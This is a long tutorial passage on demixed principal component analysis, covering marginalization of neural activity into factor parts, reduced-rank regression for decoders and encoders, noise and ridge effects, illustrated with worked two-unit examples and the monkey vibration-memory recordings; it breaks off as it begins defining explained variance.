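# Demixed principal component analysis: separating the factors mixed together in a neural network's activity

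## What problem does demixed PCA solve?

Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) is a statistical method that summarises the joint activity of many neurons in a few signals. Each signal follows, as closely as the data allow, one labelled feature of the situation, such as the stimulus an animal received or the choice it made. dPCA modifies principal component analysis (PCA), an older and widely used technique that compresses data without using labels. Neuroscientists developed dPCA for brain recordings, and it applies in the same way to the units of an artificial neural network. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016), by Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, introduced the present form of the method, which replaced a version that some of the same researchers had published in 2011.

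### Population activity as a point in space

Kobak and colleagues introduce the problem with a memory experiment on monkeys. A probe vibrated against the monkey's fingertip, stopped for three seconds, and vibrated again. The monkey then pressed one of two buttons to report which vibration had the higher frequency. The first vibration had one of six frequencies, from 10 to 34 hertz. Meanwhile, electrodes recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The data cover 832 neurons, pooled from two monkeys over many sessions.

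One run through the task is a trial. A labelled variable, such as the first frequency or the decision, is a factor, and the values it can take are its levels. A condition is one combination of levels of all the factors, so six frequencies and two decisions make 12 conditions. The monkeys erred on only about 6% of trials. The analysis leaves those out, so in these data the decision always matches which vibration was faster.

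A neuron's firing varies from trial to trial, even when the condition is the same. Kobak and colleagues therefore smoothed each spike train into a firing rate that changes over time, then averaged the rates over all trials of each condition. This gave 12 average response curves per neuron, one for each condition, and nearly ten thousand curves for all 832 neurons.

The usual way to look at all the neurons together is geometric. A unit is one recorded neuron or, in an artificial network, one coordinate of the activation vector. At any moment, the activities of all the units form a list of numbers called the population activity, or the population state in *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026). With two units, this list can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with unit 1 along one axis and unit 2 along the other. With 832 units, the space has 832 axes. Nobody can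 picture that, but distances and angles follow the same formulas as on paper. The point moves during a trial, and its path is called a trajectory.

For the monkeys, each of these points combines average responses from different days, because the experimenters recorded most of the neurons in different sessions and never observed all 832 at once.

### Mixed selectivity

An example with two invented units shows why such data are hard to read. The stimulus is high (s = +1) or low (s = −1), and the decision is the left button (d = +1) or the right button (d = −1). Unit 1 fires at 10 + 2s + d spikes per second, and unit 2 fires at 10 + s + 2d.

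| Stimulus | Decision | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | left | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| high | right | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| low | left | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| low | right | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both units respond to the stimulus and the decision, though unit 1 responds more strongly to the stimulus and unit 2 to the decision. This is called mixed selectivity. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues use the term for neurons whose firing rates vary with several task variables. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves it for nonlinear mixing, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The broader sense is more useful for dPCA because the two units in the table are already hard to interpret, even though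 they mix their factors by simple addition.

Most neurons in higher areas of the brain are like this. Many of the 832 prefrontal neurons respond to the first frequency, the decision or both, and their responses generally differ from one another. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues studied more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex and concluded that neurons seldom fall into separate functional categories. Artificial networks show mixing too. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, about a fifth of the units in a trained recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) responded to both the task's rule and the sensory input.

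How much a population mixes its factors has to be checked case by case. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* compared neurons from a frontal area of the mouse brain with synthetic neurons that mixed the same population signals at random. The real neurons differed significantly from the random mixture, and they could be sorted into groups that each carried most of the variation of particular signals, with some overlap.

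Mixing can also be useful. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that a simple weighted sum of mixed units can produce a huge number of different responses, whereas a weighted sum of highly specialised neurons cannot produce several responses that depend on more than one variable. If they are right, researchers who exclude neurons with confusing responses may lose the ones that matter. Fusi has since complained, in a release from the Zuckerman Institute (2026), that neuroscience spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood".

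### Why single units and averages mislead

If unit 1, taken alone, fires at 10 spikes per second on some trial, the stimulus may have been high and the decision right, or the stimulus low and the decision left, with a little noise in either case. The review *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* makes the same point about real prefrontal neurons, whose firing rate does not correspond unambiguously to one state of one function. Recording unit 1 for longer would reduce the noise, but the unit would still respond to both factors. Bayones and colleagues call single-neuron work indispensable because it shows what each neuron responds to, how early and how reliably, but it doesn't show what the neurons carry jointly.

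A common remedy is to select neurons and average them. The researcher uses a statistical test (an analysis of variance) to check whether each neuron's firing rate differs between the levels of a factor by more than chance would explain. The researcher keeps the neurons that pass at a chosen moment, flips the sign of those that respond in the opposite direction, and averages them all together. This gives one set of curves for the stimulus and another for the decision, with one curve per condition in each set.

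In the table, both units pass the tests for the stimulus and the decision, given enough trials. The "stimulus average" and the "decision average" are therefore identical, and both equal the last column. That column has a 10 in both middle rows, although those two conditions differ in both stimulus and decision. Averaging has removed a difference that was clear in the two units' separate responses.

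An average is one example of a linear projection: multiply each unit's activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. Geometrically, the weights define an axis through the space, and the sum gives the position of the point along that axis, up to a change of scale. Averaging uses equal weights, and other weights do much better here. Subtract the mean of 10 from both units, which leaves 2s + d and s + 2d, and then take twice unit 1 minus unit 2:

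2(2s + d) − (s + 2d) = 3s

The decision has dropped out. Similarly, twice unit 2 minus unit 1 gives 3d, with no stimulus term. So we can recover each factor from the two units together, even though each unit alone mixes them. Simple algebra gives the weights for two units with known formulas, but finding them for 832 noisy neurons without formulas takes a method like demixed PCA.

### What ordinary PCA does

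PCA is the obvious candidate because it chooses weights, using variances and covariances. The variance of a unit is its average squared difference from its mean. For unit 1 the differences are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Unit 2 also has variance 5, so the total variance is 10. The covariance of two units is the average product of their differences from their means, here (9 − 1 − 1 + 9)/4 = 4. It is positive because the two units tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is a square table of the covariances between all pairs of units, with the variances on its diagonal.

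Now put the whole recording into a matrix X, with one row per unit and one column per moment in each condition, and subtract each row's mean. PCA compresses X with a matrix D that has one row of weights for every component wanted. The product DX contains the components. To get back to the units, PCA applies the same weights in reverse, as the transposed matrix Dᵀ. The best D is the one that makes the reconstruction error smallest:

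L = ‖X − DᵀDX‖²

The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The squared weights of each component sum to 1, and the axes of different components are at right angles to each other. Bayones and colleagues set out the standard solution, in which the axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ranked by how much the data vary along each. The first axis is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on.

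For the two invented units, the first axis gives both units the same weight, 1/√2. The component along it is 3(s + d)/√2, with a variance of 9, so a single number per condition keeps 90% of the total variance of 10. This compresses the data very well, but the component mixes stimulus and decision equally. The second component, (s − d)/√2, has the remaining variance of 1 and is just as mixed.

PCA produces this outcome for two reasons. First, its loss depends only on X and D, not on the labels, so reassigning the four conditions' labels at random would leave the axes unchanged. Second, PCA's axes must be perpendicular. A change of stimulus moves the point by 2 along unit 1 for every 1 along unit 2, and a change of decision moves it by 1 along unit 1 for every 2 along unit 2. These directions are only about 37 degrees apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes can line up with both.

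### The vibration recordings

In the monkey data, Kobak and colleagues found that the first six principal components capture 69% of the variance of the average responses, reducing 832 curves per condition to six. But the components are hard to interpret because strong changes over the course of the trial dominate them, and several also vary with the stimulus and the decision. The two-unit example left out this large effect of time. Bayones and colleagues note that leading principal components often reflect only the progress of the trial, which looks much the same in every condition.

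The methods that do use the labels give very different results. Averaging the significantly responsive neurons yields one component for the stimulus and one for the decision, which together capture 23% of the variance. A related approach uses linear regression to weight all 832 neurons by how strongly each depends on a factor, and its two components capture 22%. In both pairs, decision-related activity still shows in the stimulus component, and stimulus-related activity in the decision component. Kobak and colleagues remark that someone who saw only these components could not work out what the original activity had looked like.

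The comparison is a little unfair to the label-based methods. It uses six principal components but only two components from each of the other methods, and neither pair includes a component for the changes that all conditions share, which are prominent in the PCA result. Even so, two principal components would keep at least as much variance as either pair, because PCA keeps the most variance possible for a given number of linear components. The more serious problem with averaging and regression is that their components still mix the factors, which the labels were meant to separate.

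dPCA has two goals, and it pursues them together: to keep as much of the variance of the original activity as possible, and to tie each component to a single factor. They pull against each other. In the two-unit example, a component that follows the stimulus alone can account for at most 5 of the 10 units of variance, against 9 for the first principal component. Yet a stimulus component and a decision component between them account for all 10, as two principal components do. Demixing made the single component a poorer summary and cost the pair nothing. Real data need not be so obliging, but in the vibration recordings the loss turned out to be small, with dPCA's components capturing almost as much variance as those of ordinary PCA.

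## How is activity divided among the factors?

Before dPCA can tie a component to the stimulus or the decision, it has to determine how much of the activity belongs to each. The labels alone aren't enough for this, because every condition combines a level of every factor. Bayones and colleagues describe dPCA as two steps, first dividing the activity among the factors and then fitting the components. The first step is a series of averages and subtractions called marginalization. Each part of the activity it produces is also called a marginalization, and belongs to one factor or one combination of factors.

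### One unit and two factors

In an invented example, the stimulus is A or B and the decision is 1 or 2. Averaged over trials, one unit fires at 9 spikes per second in condition A1, 5 in A2, 3 in B1 and 3 in B2.

The grand mean of the four rates is 5. Averaging over the decisions gives 7 for stimulus A and 3 for stimulus B. Subtracting the grand mean leaves the effect of the stimulus, which is +2 for A and −2 for B. Averaging over the stimuli gives 6 for decision 1 and 4 for decision 2, so the effects of the decisions are +1 and −1, respectively.

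If these effects added up, the unit would fire at 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 in condition A1, but it fires at 9. The extra 1 is the interaction, the part of the activity that depends on the combination of factors.

| Condition | Rate | Grand mean | Stimulus | Decision | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 5 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| A2 | 5 | 5 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| B1 | 3 | 5 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| B2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

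From decision 1 to decision 2, the rate drops by 4 with stimulus A and doesn't change with stimulus B. The decision column shows the average of these two changes, a drop of 2, which is correct for neither stimulus. The interaction column corrects this by adding a further drop of 2 for stimulus A and a rise of 2 for stimulus B.

The variance also divides among the three columns. The four rates differ from their mean by 4, 0, −2 and −2, so their variance is (16 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6. The stimulus column has a variance of 4, and the decision and interaction columns have a variance of 1 each. These add up to 6, so the stimulus accounts for two thirds of this unit's variance.

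### Why use averages?

*Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of the method, justifies the averages as best guesses. To minimize the mean squared error, someone who knows neither the stimulus nor the decision should guess 5, and the error is then the full variance, 6. Once they know the stimulus, they should guess 7 or 3, and the error falls to 2. Adding the effect of the decision brings it down to 1, and adding the interaction brings it to 0. If they learn the decision first, the error falls from 6 to 5, and adding the effect of the stimulus brings it to 1, so each factor removes the same amount in either order.

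The same four numbers can be divided in other ways. Regression often uses one condition as a baseline. With B2 as the baseline, the unit starts from 3, stimulus A adds 2, decision 1 adds nothing, and an interaction of 4 brings condition A1 to its rate of 9. The decision no longer has an effect of its own, and the interaction is much larger. The size of an interaction therefore depends on how it is defined.

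Marginalization requires each part of the activity to average to zero over every factor it depends on. In the table, the stimulus column averages to zero over A and B. The interaction column averages to zero over the decisions for each stimulus, and over the stimuli for each decision. Kobak and colleagues prove that only one division meets this requirement and adds up to the original data.

### The general formula and analysis of variance

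The procedure extends to any number of factors. Let φ be a set of factors, such as the stimulus alone or the stimulus and the decision together. To find the part that belongs to φ, average the data over all the factors outside φ and subtract the parts that belong to smaller sets:

x̄_φ = ⟨x⟩_(all factors outside φ) − Σ x̄_τ, summed over every set τ that is smaller than φ and contained in it

The angle brackets stand for an average over whatever the subscript lists, including repeated trials. The smallest set is the empty one, and its part is the grand mean. For two factors, working through the subtractions gives

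interaction = condition average − stimulus average − decision average + grand mean

In condition A1 this is 9 − 7 − 6 + 5 = 1, as before. M factors give 2^M parts, including the grand mean, so three factors give 8 parts and five give 32.

This is the linear model behind factorial analysis of variance (ANOVA), the test that researchers use to pick out neurons for averaging. In that model, each rate is the sum of a mean, an effect for its level of each factor, and an effect for its combination of levels. The example has 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 unknowns, too many for four rates to determine. ANOVA therefore adds the constraint that the effects sum to zero over each factor, which is the rule above, so it gives the same numbers.

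Unlike ANOVA, marginalization doesn't test whether chance could explain an effect. With noisy data, it nearly always produces a nonzero stimulus part, even for a unit that doesn't respond to the stimulus. The calculations also differ slightly. ANOVA divides each sum of squares by its own number of degrees of freedom (the number of values free to vary), whereas Kobak and colleagues divide them all by the total number of data points. The variances add up only if they have a common denominator.

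### Why the variances add up

Squaring a sum produces the square of each term and also the products of different terms, called cross terms. The variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances only if these cross terms average to zero, which they usually don't.

In the example, the product of the stimulus effect and the decision effect averages to zero. For stimulus A the products are 2 × 1 and 2 × (−1), which cancel, and the products for stimulus B cancel as well. The same is true of any two different parts, because one of them depends on a factor that the other does not. Averaging over that factor, with all the others held fixed, gives zero for the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so their product also averages to zero.

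This makes the parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Each entry in the interaction column above is half the product of the stimulus and decision effects, so those two columns completely determine the interaction, even though it has zero covariance with each of them.

The proof also needs balanced data, meaning the same number of samples in every condition. Suppose the experiment has 100 trials each of A1 and B2 but only 10 each of A2 and B1. The product of the stimulus and decision effects is 2 in the common conditions and −2 in the rare ones, so it averages about 1.6 over all trials. Some of the variance then belongs to the stimulus and the decision jointly, and their separate variances no longer add up to the total. Kobak and colleagues show the same problem with two simulated units. The units are uncorrelated when each of four conditions has 10 data points, but their correlation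 is 0.8 when two of the conditions have 100. Weighting all conditions equally, regardless of how many trials each has, avoids this problem.

### Why time is treated differently

In a recording, time is also a factor. Time, stimulus and decision give eight parts: the grand mean, one part for each factor, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three together. By definition, the pure stimulus part has the same value at every moment of the trial. A simple case shows why that isn't useful.

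Suppose a unit fires at 5 spikes per second before the stimulus arrives, then at 7 if the stimulus is A and at 3 if it is B. Averaged over the two moments, the rate is 6 for A and 4 for B, so the pure stimulus part is +1 or −1. By itself, this part would imply that the unit distinguished A from B before either appeared. The interaction between stimulus and time corrects this error. For A it is −1 before the stimulus and +1 after it, and for B the signs are reversed. The two parts sum to 0 before the stimulus and ±2 after it, which matches how far the unit's rate was from its overall average of 5.

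Kobak and colleagues therefore add the steady effect of each factor to its interaction with time. They see little sense in separating the two, since they expect every component of neural activity to change over a trial. With x̄ for the grand mean and the letters t, s and d for time, stimulus and decision, a single measurement of one unit becomes

x = x̄ + x̄_t + (x̄_s + x̄_ts) + (x̄_d + x̄_td) + (x̄_sd + x̄_tsd) + noise

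The term x̄_t is the condition-independent part, which changes with time but is the same in every condition. It is not paired with a term that is constant in time, because that term would be the grand mean. The three brackets are the stimulus part, the decision part and the stimulus-decision interaction.

In practice there is no need to work out all eight parts and then combine them:

1. Subtract the unit's grand mean, then average over all conditions at each moment. This is the condition-independent part.
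2. Subtract that from the condition averages. Average the remainder over the decisions to get the stimulus part, and over the stimuli to get the decision part.
3. Whatever the condition averages still contain is the interaction.

The noise is the difference between a single trial and the average for its condition. It includes the effects of anything the experimenters didn't label, such as the animal's attention, as long as those effects vary from trial to trial. If attention rises and falls at the same moments in every trial, its effects go into the condition-independent part instead. Kobak and colleagues raise this possibility about their own recordings.

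Averaging over a limited number of trials leaves some noise, which is divided among the parts in proportion to their degrees of freedom. The vibration recordings have six stimuli, two decisions and 501 time points. That gives 500 degrees of freedom for the condition-independent part, 2,505 for the stimulus, 501 for the decision and 2,505 for the interaction. The stimulus and interaction parts would therefore each contain about 42% of the leftover noise, even if no neuron responded to the stimulus, so Kobak and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise from each part before reporting its share of the variance.

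Researchers choose how to group the parts, and their choices have differed. In the 2011 version of the method, Brendel, Romo and Machens's *Demixed Principal Component Analysis* subtracted the grand mean, kept the remaining seven parts separate, and pooled them with time only when reporting shares of variance. In 2014, Kobak and colleagues split the stimulus, decision and interaction parts into separate periods of the trial, so that activity during the delay between the two vibrations had its own stimulus part. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) uses a coarser division. It applies dPCA to people's spoken narratives after a language model has turned each utterance into a list of 1,536 numbers, and it separates only two parts, the changes over time that two kinds of narrative share and whatever distinguishes the two kinds.

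### From one unit to many

For a whole population, the procedure runs on each unit separately. Stacking the results gives matrices with one row per unit, and if the grand means have already been subtracted, the recording X is their sum:

X = X_t + X_ts + X_td + X_tsd + X_noise

The subscripts label the grouped parts, so X_ts is the whole stimulus part. All the matrices are the same size as X, so the condition-independent matrix X_t, for example, repeats the same values for every condition and trial.

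With balanced data, the covariance matrices add in the same way, C = C_t + C_ts + C_td + C_tsd + C_noise, because the cross terms between units vanish, as they do within a single unit. The two units from the earlier example, with responses 2s + d and s + 2d around their means, illustrate this. The stimulus part is 2s in unit 1 and s in unit 2, the decision part is d in unit 1 and 2d in unit 2, and there is no interaction.

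| | Variance of unit 1 | Variance of unit 2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus part | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision part | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The bottom row matches the variances and covariance of the full responses.

Activity can be divided this way even when the units are not neurons and time is not one of the factors. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies a two-way ANOVA to the internal activity of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its factors are the task and the current token (a word or piece of a word), and it uses the size of the interaction to test whether their effects simply add. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) similarly separates the average effect of a token's position from that of the sequence it belongs to.

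### Why this is not yet a readout

Marginalization divides average activity, and it needs the labels to do so. For the unit in the first table, the stimulus part of a new trial is +2 if the stimulus was A and −2 if it was B. This value is found from the label alone, without using the trial's recorded activity.

An obvious next move is to run ordinary PCA on the stimulus part and use the resulting axis as a readout. In the two-unit example, that axis has weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and applying them to the full activity gives

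2(2s + d) + (s + 2d) = 5s + 4d

so the supposed stimulus readout depends on the decision almost as strongly as on the stimulus. The stimulus and decision parts are uncorrelated across conditions, but marginalization does nothing to widen the narrow angle between their directions in the space of units.

Brendel and colleagues tried a version of this shortcut on the vibration recordings. They took the leading axes of each part, made them perpendicular to one another, and kept those with the most variance. The resulting axes mostly captured activity related to time and little related to the decision. Together they captured 84.6% of the variance, compared with 91.7% for ordinary PCA. The weights that isolated the stimulus earlier, 2 and −1, point in quite a different direction from the stimulus part itself. To find such weights, dPCA fits a linear map from the full activity to each part, using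 the part only as the target.

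## How are the components computed?

dPCA runs a separate regression for each part of the activity. For the stimulus part, it looks for a few weighted sums of the units and a way to rebuild every unit's stimulus part from those sums alone. Kobak and colleagues write the loss for a part φ as

L_φ = ‖X_φ − F D X‖²

X is the recorded activity and X_φ is the part of it that belongs to φ. The decoder D produces the components DX, as in PCA, and the encoder F, with one column per component, maps them back onto the units. The full loss is a sum with one term for each part. Each part has its own encoder and decoder, so dPCA can minimize the terms one at a time.

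The regression predicts an average, X_φ, from the full activity, X. Using X as both input and target would give ordinary PCA, and using X_φ as both would give PCA of the stimulus part alone, the shortcut that gave 5s + 4d in the previous section. Because that shortcut leaves the decision, the passage of time and the noise out of the fit, nothing keeps them out of the readout. dPCA has to recover the stimulus part from activity that still contains everything else. The labels are needed only to build the target, so the finished decoder works on a new trial without them.

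For balanced data, the loss splits into two terms:

‖X_φ − FDX‖² = ‖X_φ − FDX_φ‖² + ‖FD(X − X_φ)‖²

The first term is the variance of the chosen part that the reconstruction misses. The second is leakage, the variance that enters the reconstruction from all the other parts and from noise. The cross term is zero because X_φ is uncorrelated with the rest of the activity. dPCA minimizes the sum, so the best solution can include some leakage if removing it would increase the missed variance by more.

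### A two-unit example

Two invented units respond to a stimulus s and a context c, such as which of two rules applies. Each factor is +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and for now there is no noise. Measured from their means, the units' activities are

unit 1 = s + c
unit 2 = c

The activity of the two units is a point x = s·a + c·b, where a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1). Changing the stimulus moves the point along a, and changing the context moves it along b, which is 45 degrees from a. The stimulus part of the activity, s·a, is s in unit 1 and zero in unit 2.

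Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves s, so the stimulus decoder is (1, −1). The encoder is (1, 0), because rebuilding the stimulus part means putting s into unit 1 and nothing into unit 2. The reconstruction is exact, so both terms of the loss are zero.

As with the earlier pair of units, neither the first PCA axis nor the direction in which the stimulus moves the population (now the encoder axis) gives a clean readout. The covariance matrix is C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so the first PCA axis is about (0.85, 0.53).

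| Axis used as readout | Weights | Result | Variance due to stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus decoder | (1, −1) | s | 100% |
| Stimulus encoder | (1, 0) | s + c | 50% |
| First PCA axis | (0.85, 0.53) | 0.85s + 1.38c | 28% |

### Why the encoder and decoder must differ

In PCA, the encoder is Dᵀ. If the stimulus decoder (1, −1) also had to act as the encoder, the reconstruction would put a stimulus signal into unit 2, which has none. The best single axis for both roles has weights of about (0.85, −0.53). It reads out 0.85s + 0.32c and leaves an average loss of 0.38 per data point, compared with a variance of 1 for the whole stimulus part. Separate encoders and decoders reduce the loss to zero.

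In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use the same pair of formulas to warn brain-imaging researchers that a large weight on a measurement channel doesn't mean the channel contains the signal. In one example, the first channel picks up the signal plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the distractor. The best weights are again 1 and −1, although the second channel contains no signal. In a noisy example, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true class, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

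The decoder depends on what it has to cancel. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that, in linear models generally, the weights rotate when the distractor's direction rotates, even if the signal stays the same. In the two-unit example, changing b to (1, 2) changes the stimulus decoder to (1, −½), although both units respond to the stimulus as before and the encoder is still (1, 0). The encoder therefore shows which units carry a component, and how strongly.

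### Solving the regression

With two noiseless units, the decoder can be found by inspection. The general solution starts by ignoring any limit on the number of components. The product FD is then an arbitrary square matrix A, and minimizing ‖X_φ − AX‖² is ordinary least squares, with the solution

A = X_φ Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹

Limiting the fit to q components restricts A to a rank of at most q, so everything it predicts is a combination of q signals. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains its more familiar use in neuroscience, predicting one brain area's activity from another's through a few shared signals. In dPCA, the input and the target come from the same population.

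The rank limit turns out to be easy to handle. The errors of the least-squares fit, X_φ − AX, are uncorrelated with every unit in X, since otherwise a change of weights would reduce them further. For any matrix A_q of rank q, the loss therefore splits again:

‖X_φ − A_qX‖² = ‖X_φ − AX‖² + ‖AX − A_qX‖²

The choice of A_q affects only the last term, which is smallest when A_qX is the best rank-q approximation to the least-squares prediction AX. By a standard result, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, PCA supplies that approximation. So Kobak and colleagues compute the components in three steps:

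1. Find the least-squares matrix A.
2. Run PCA on the prediction AX, and put its q leading directions into the columns of a matrix U.
3. Set F = U and D = UᵀA.

The second step is needed because the best rank-q approximation to A itself can keep the wrong input. In one of Wu and Pillow's examples, the first input has twice the weight of the second, but the second has nine times the variance of the first. The squared weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the approximation to A keeps the first input. The variance each input contributes to the prediction is its squared weight times its variance, which gives a ratio of 4 to 9, so reduced-rank regression correctly keeps the second.

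For the two-unit example, divide both products in the formula for A by the number of data points, which turns them into covariances. The covariance of the stimulus part with the full activity is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and the inverse of C is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying them gives

A = [[1, −1], [0, 0]]

The prediction AX is s in unit 1 and zero in unit 2. It varies only along (1, 0), so the encoder is U = (1, 0) and the decoder is UᵀA = (1, −1), as before. The same steps for the context give the encoder (1, 1)/√2 and the decoder (0, √2). The context component is √2·c because the encoder (1, 1) is divided by √2 to give it length 1, and the decoder is multiplied by √2 to compensate.

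The encoder's length has to be fixed because the loss depends only on the product FD. Doubling F and halving D doesn't change the loss, and neither does mixing several components together if the encoder undoes the mixing. Kobak and colleagues remove this freedom by giving the encoders unit length, making them perpendicular within each part, and ordering the components by variance. A component's sign is still arbitrary, so a stimulus component means the same thing when flipped upside down. With these rules, computing more components doesn't change the ones already found.

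The stimulus has one component in this example because its effect always lies along a single line. In a recording, the direction of the effect can change during a trial, so one factor may need several components. The published software, *dPCA*, lets the user choose how many components to use for each part.

Kobak and colleagues also describe an approximation that helps explain how the decoders work. They run PCA on each part separately, use the leading directions as encoders, put all the encoders side by side in one matrix, and take its pseudo-inverse (the equivalent of an inverse for matrices that need not be square). Each row of the pseudo-inverse is a decoder that responds to its own encoder and cancels all the others. For the two invented units, this gives exactly the decoders above. In their recordings, ten directions per part gave a close match to dPCA, while too few led to poor demixing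 and too many to overfitting. The approximation also shows that dPCA will separate parts poorly when they share a direction, because no decoder can cancel a direction that coincides with its own encoder.

### What noise does to the decoder

Now add independent noise with a variance of 1 to each unit on every trial. The target stays the same, assuming enough trials to average the noise away. The covariance of the input becomes [[3, 1], [1, 2]], and the three steps give a stimulus decoder of (0.4, −0.2), with the encoder still at (1, 0). The component is

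0.4(s + c) − 0.2c + noise = 0.4s + 0.2c + noise

The component now depends partly on context, even though the decoder (1, −1) would still cancel context completely. But that decoder subtracts one noisy unit from another, which adds their noise together and would give the component a noise variance of 2. This noise is its only error, so the loss per data point would also be 2. A decoder that always returned zero would have a loss of only 1.

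Reducing the weights helps, and the best decoder that removes all the context is (⅓, −⅓). The table compares it with the best decoder that ignores unit 2 and with the dPCA solution.

| Decoder | Missed stimulus variance | Context leakage | Noise | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, −0.33) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| (0.33, 0) | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| (0.4, −0.2) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

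Unit 2 is useful only for cancelling the context, and it adds noise of its own. Removing all the context is as bad here as leaving unit 2 out. dPCA's solution is between the two, with half as much weight on unit 2 as on unit 1.

The size of the leak depends on the noise. If each unit has noise variance v, the component is proportional to (1 + v)s + vc. Excluding noise, the stimulus accounts for 99% of the component's variance at v = 0.1 and 80% at v = 1. As v grows very large, the decoder turns towards the encoder axis and the stimulus's share approaches 50%.

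The mixing also depends on the angle between the factors' directions. If the context affected only unit 2, its direction would be perpendicular to that of the stimulus. The same noise would then shrink the stimulus decoder to (0.5, 0), and no context would leak in. So a component can mix two factors even when their directions are distinct, if the angle between them is narrow and the units are noisy.

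### The ridge penalty

A least-squares fit can also go wrong because the data are limited. Suppose the version without noise has a third unit that is an exact copy of unit 2. The weights (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (1, 99, −100) all recover s perfectly, and XXᵀ has no inverse, so the formula for A can't be used. On new data, even a small difference between units 2 and 3 would cause a large error in the readout with the weights 99 and −100.

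The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a cost for large weights:

L_φ = ‖X_φ − FDX‖² + μ‖FD‖²

The least-squares step becomes

A = X_φ Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + μI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any positive μ the inverse exists. With the duplicated unit, a very small penalty gives weights close to (1, −½, −½), which divide the job of cancelling the context equally.

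The penalty can also help when the inverse exists but the data are noisy. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of the monkey brain from 111 neurons in another. On held-out data, ordinary reduced-rank regression predicted best with four components. The ridge version kept improving up to seven, and it was more accurate for every number of components they tried.

In dPCA, however, the penalty can undo some of the demixing. As *Fractional ridge regression* (2020) explains, ridge regression shrinks weights least along directions in which the input varies most, and most along those in which it varies least. The two original units have variances of about 2.62 and 0.38 along their principal axes. With one data point for each of the four conditions, a penalty of μ = 4 (1 per data point) multiplies the weights along these axes by 0.72 and 0.28. The decoder (1, −1) lies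 mostly along the low-variance axis, so the penalty weakens the subtraction between units that cancels the context. The result is (0.4, −0.2), the same decoder that noise produced.

The match is exact because equal, independent noise in every unit adds the same kind of term to the loss as the penalty does. Kobak and colleagues use this when they fit dPCA to responses averaged over trials, as they do for all their recordings. If X now stands for the averaged activity, with n columns, and C_noise for the covariance of the trial-to-trial noise, then

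A = X_φ Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + n C_noise + μI)⁻¹

The decoder accounts for the noise of single trials, even though the fit uses only averages and a noise estimate. Setting μ = (λ‖X‖)² makes penalties comparable between datasets, and λ is chosen by testing on held-out trials.

With a penalty, the second step of the solution is no longer exact. Kobak and colleagues take the principal directions of the prediction AX. The derivation in Wu and Pillow's appendix instead gives the leading eigenvectors of X_φ Xᵀ(X Xᵀ + μI)⁻¹X X_φᵀ, although the formula in their main text matches Kobak and colleagues' method. The two methods agree when μ is zero or when the part has only one direction, as in the example, but otherwise they can differ slightly. Both have closed-form solutions. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) credits the ridge version to Mukherjee and Zhu.

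### Which axes are perpendicular

Encoders that belong to the same part, such as the stimulus encoders, are always perpendicular to one another because they are principal directions of one prediction. Kobak and colleagues note that this can make the second and third stimulus components hard to interpret, since their axes have to be perpendicular to the earlier ones even if the brain's signals are not.

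Encoders from different parts need not be perpendicular. The stimulus and context encoders above, for example, are 45 degrees apart. If such encoders are nearly perpendicular in a recording, that is a finding about the data. Decoders need not be perpendicular to each other either, even within one part. For perfect demixing, each decoder has to be perpendicular to the other factors' encoders, as (1, −1) is to (1, 1).

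Some researchers want perpendicular axes anyway. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* applies dPCA to neural activity in animals running a maze whose goals changed between blocks of trials. The researchers kept one component for the block and two for the animal's position, then made them perpendicular by removing the block component's projection from the position components. A step like this can mix the factors again. In the two-unit example, removing the stimulus decoder's projection from the context decoder turns a pure readout of c into one proportional to s + 2c.

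### Explained variance and the demixing index

Kobak and colleagues report two numbers for each component. Explained variance measures how much of the whole trial-averaged activity the component reconstructs:

R² = (‖X‖² − ‖X − FDX‖²) / ‖X‖²

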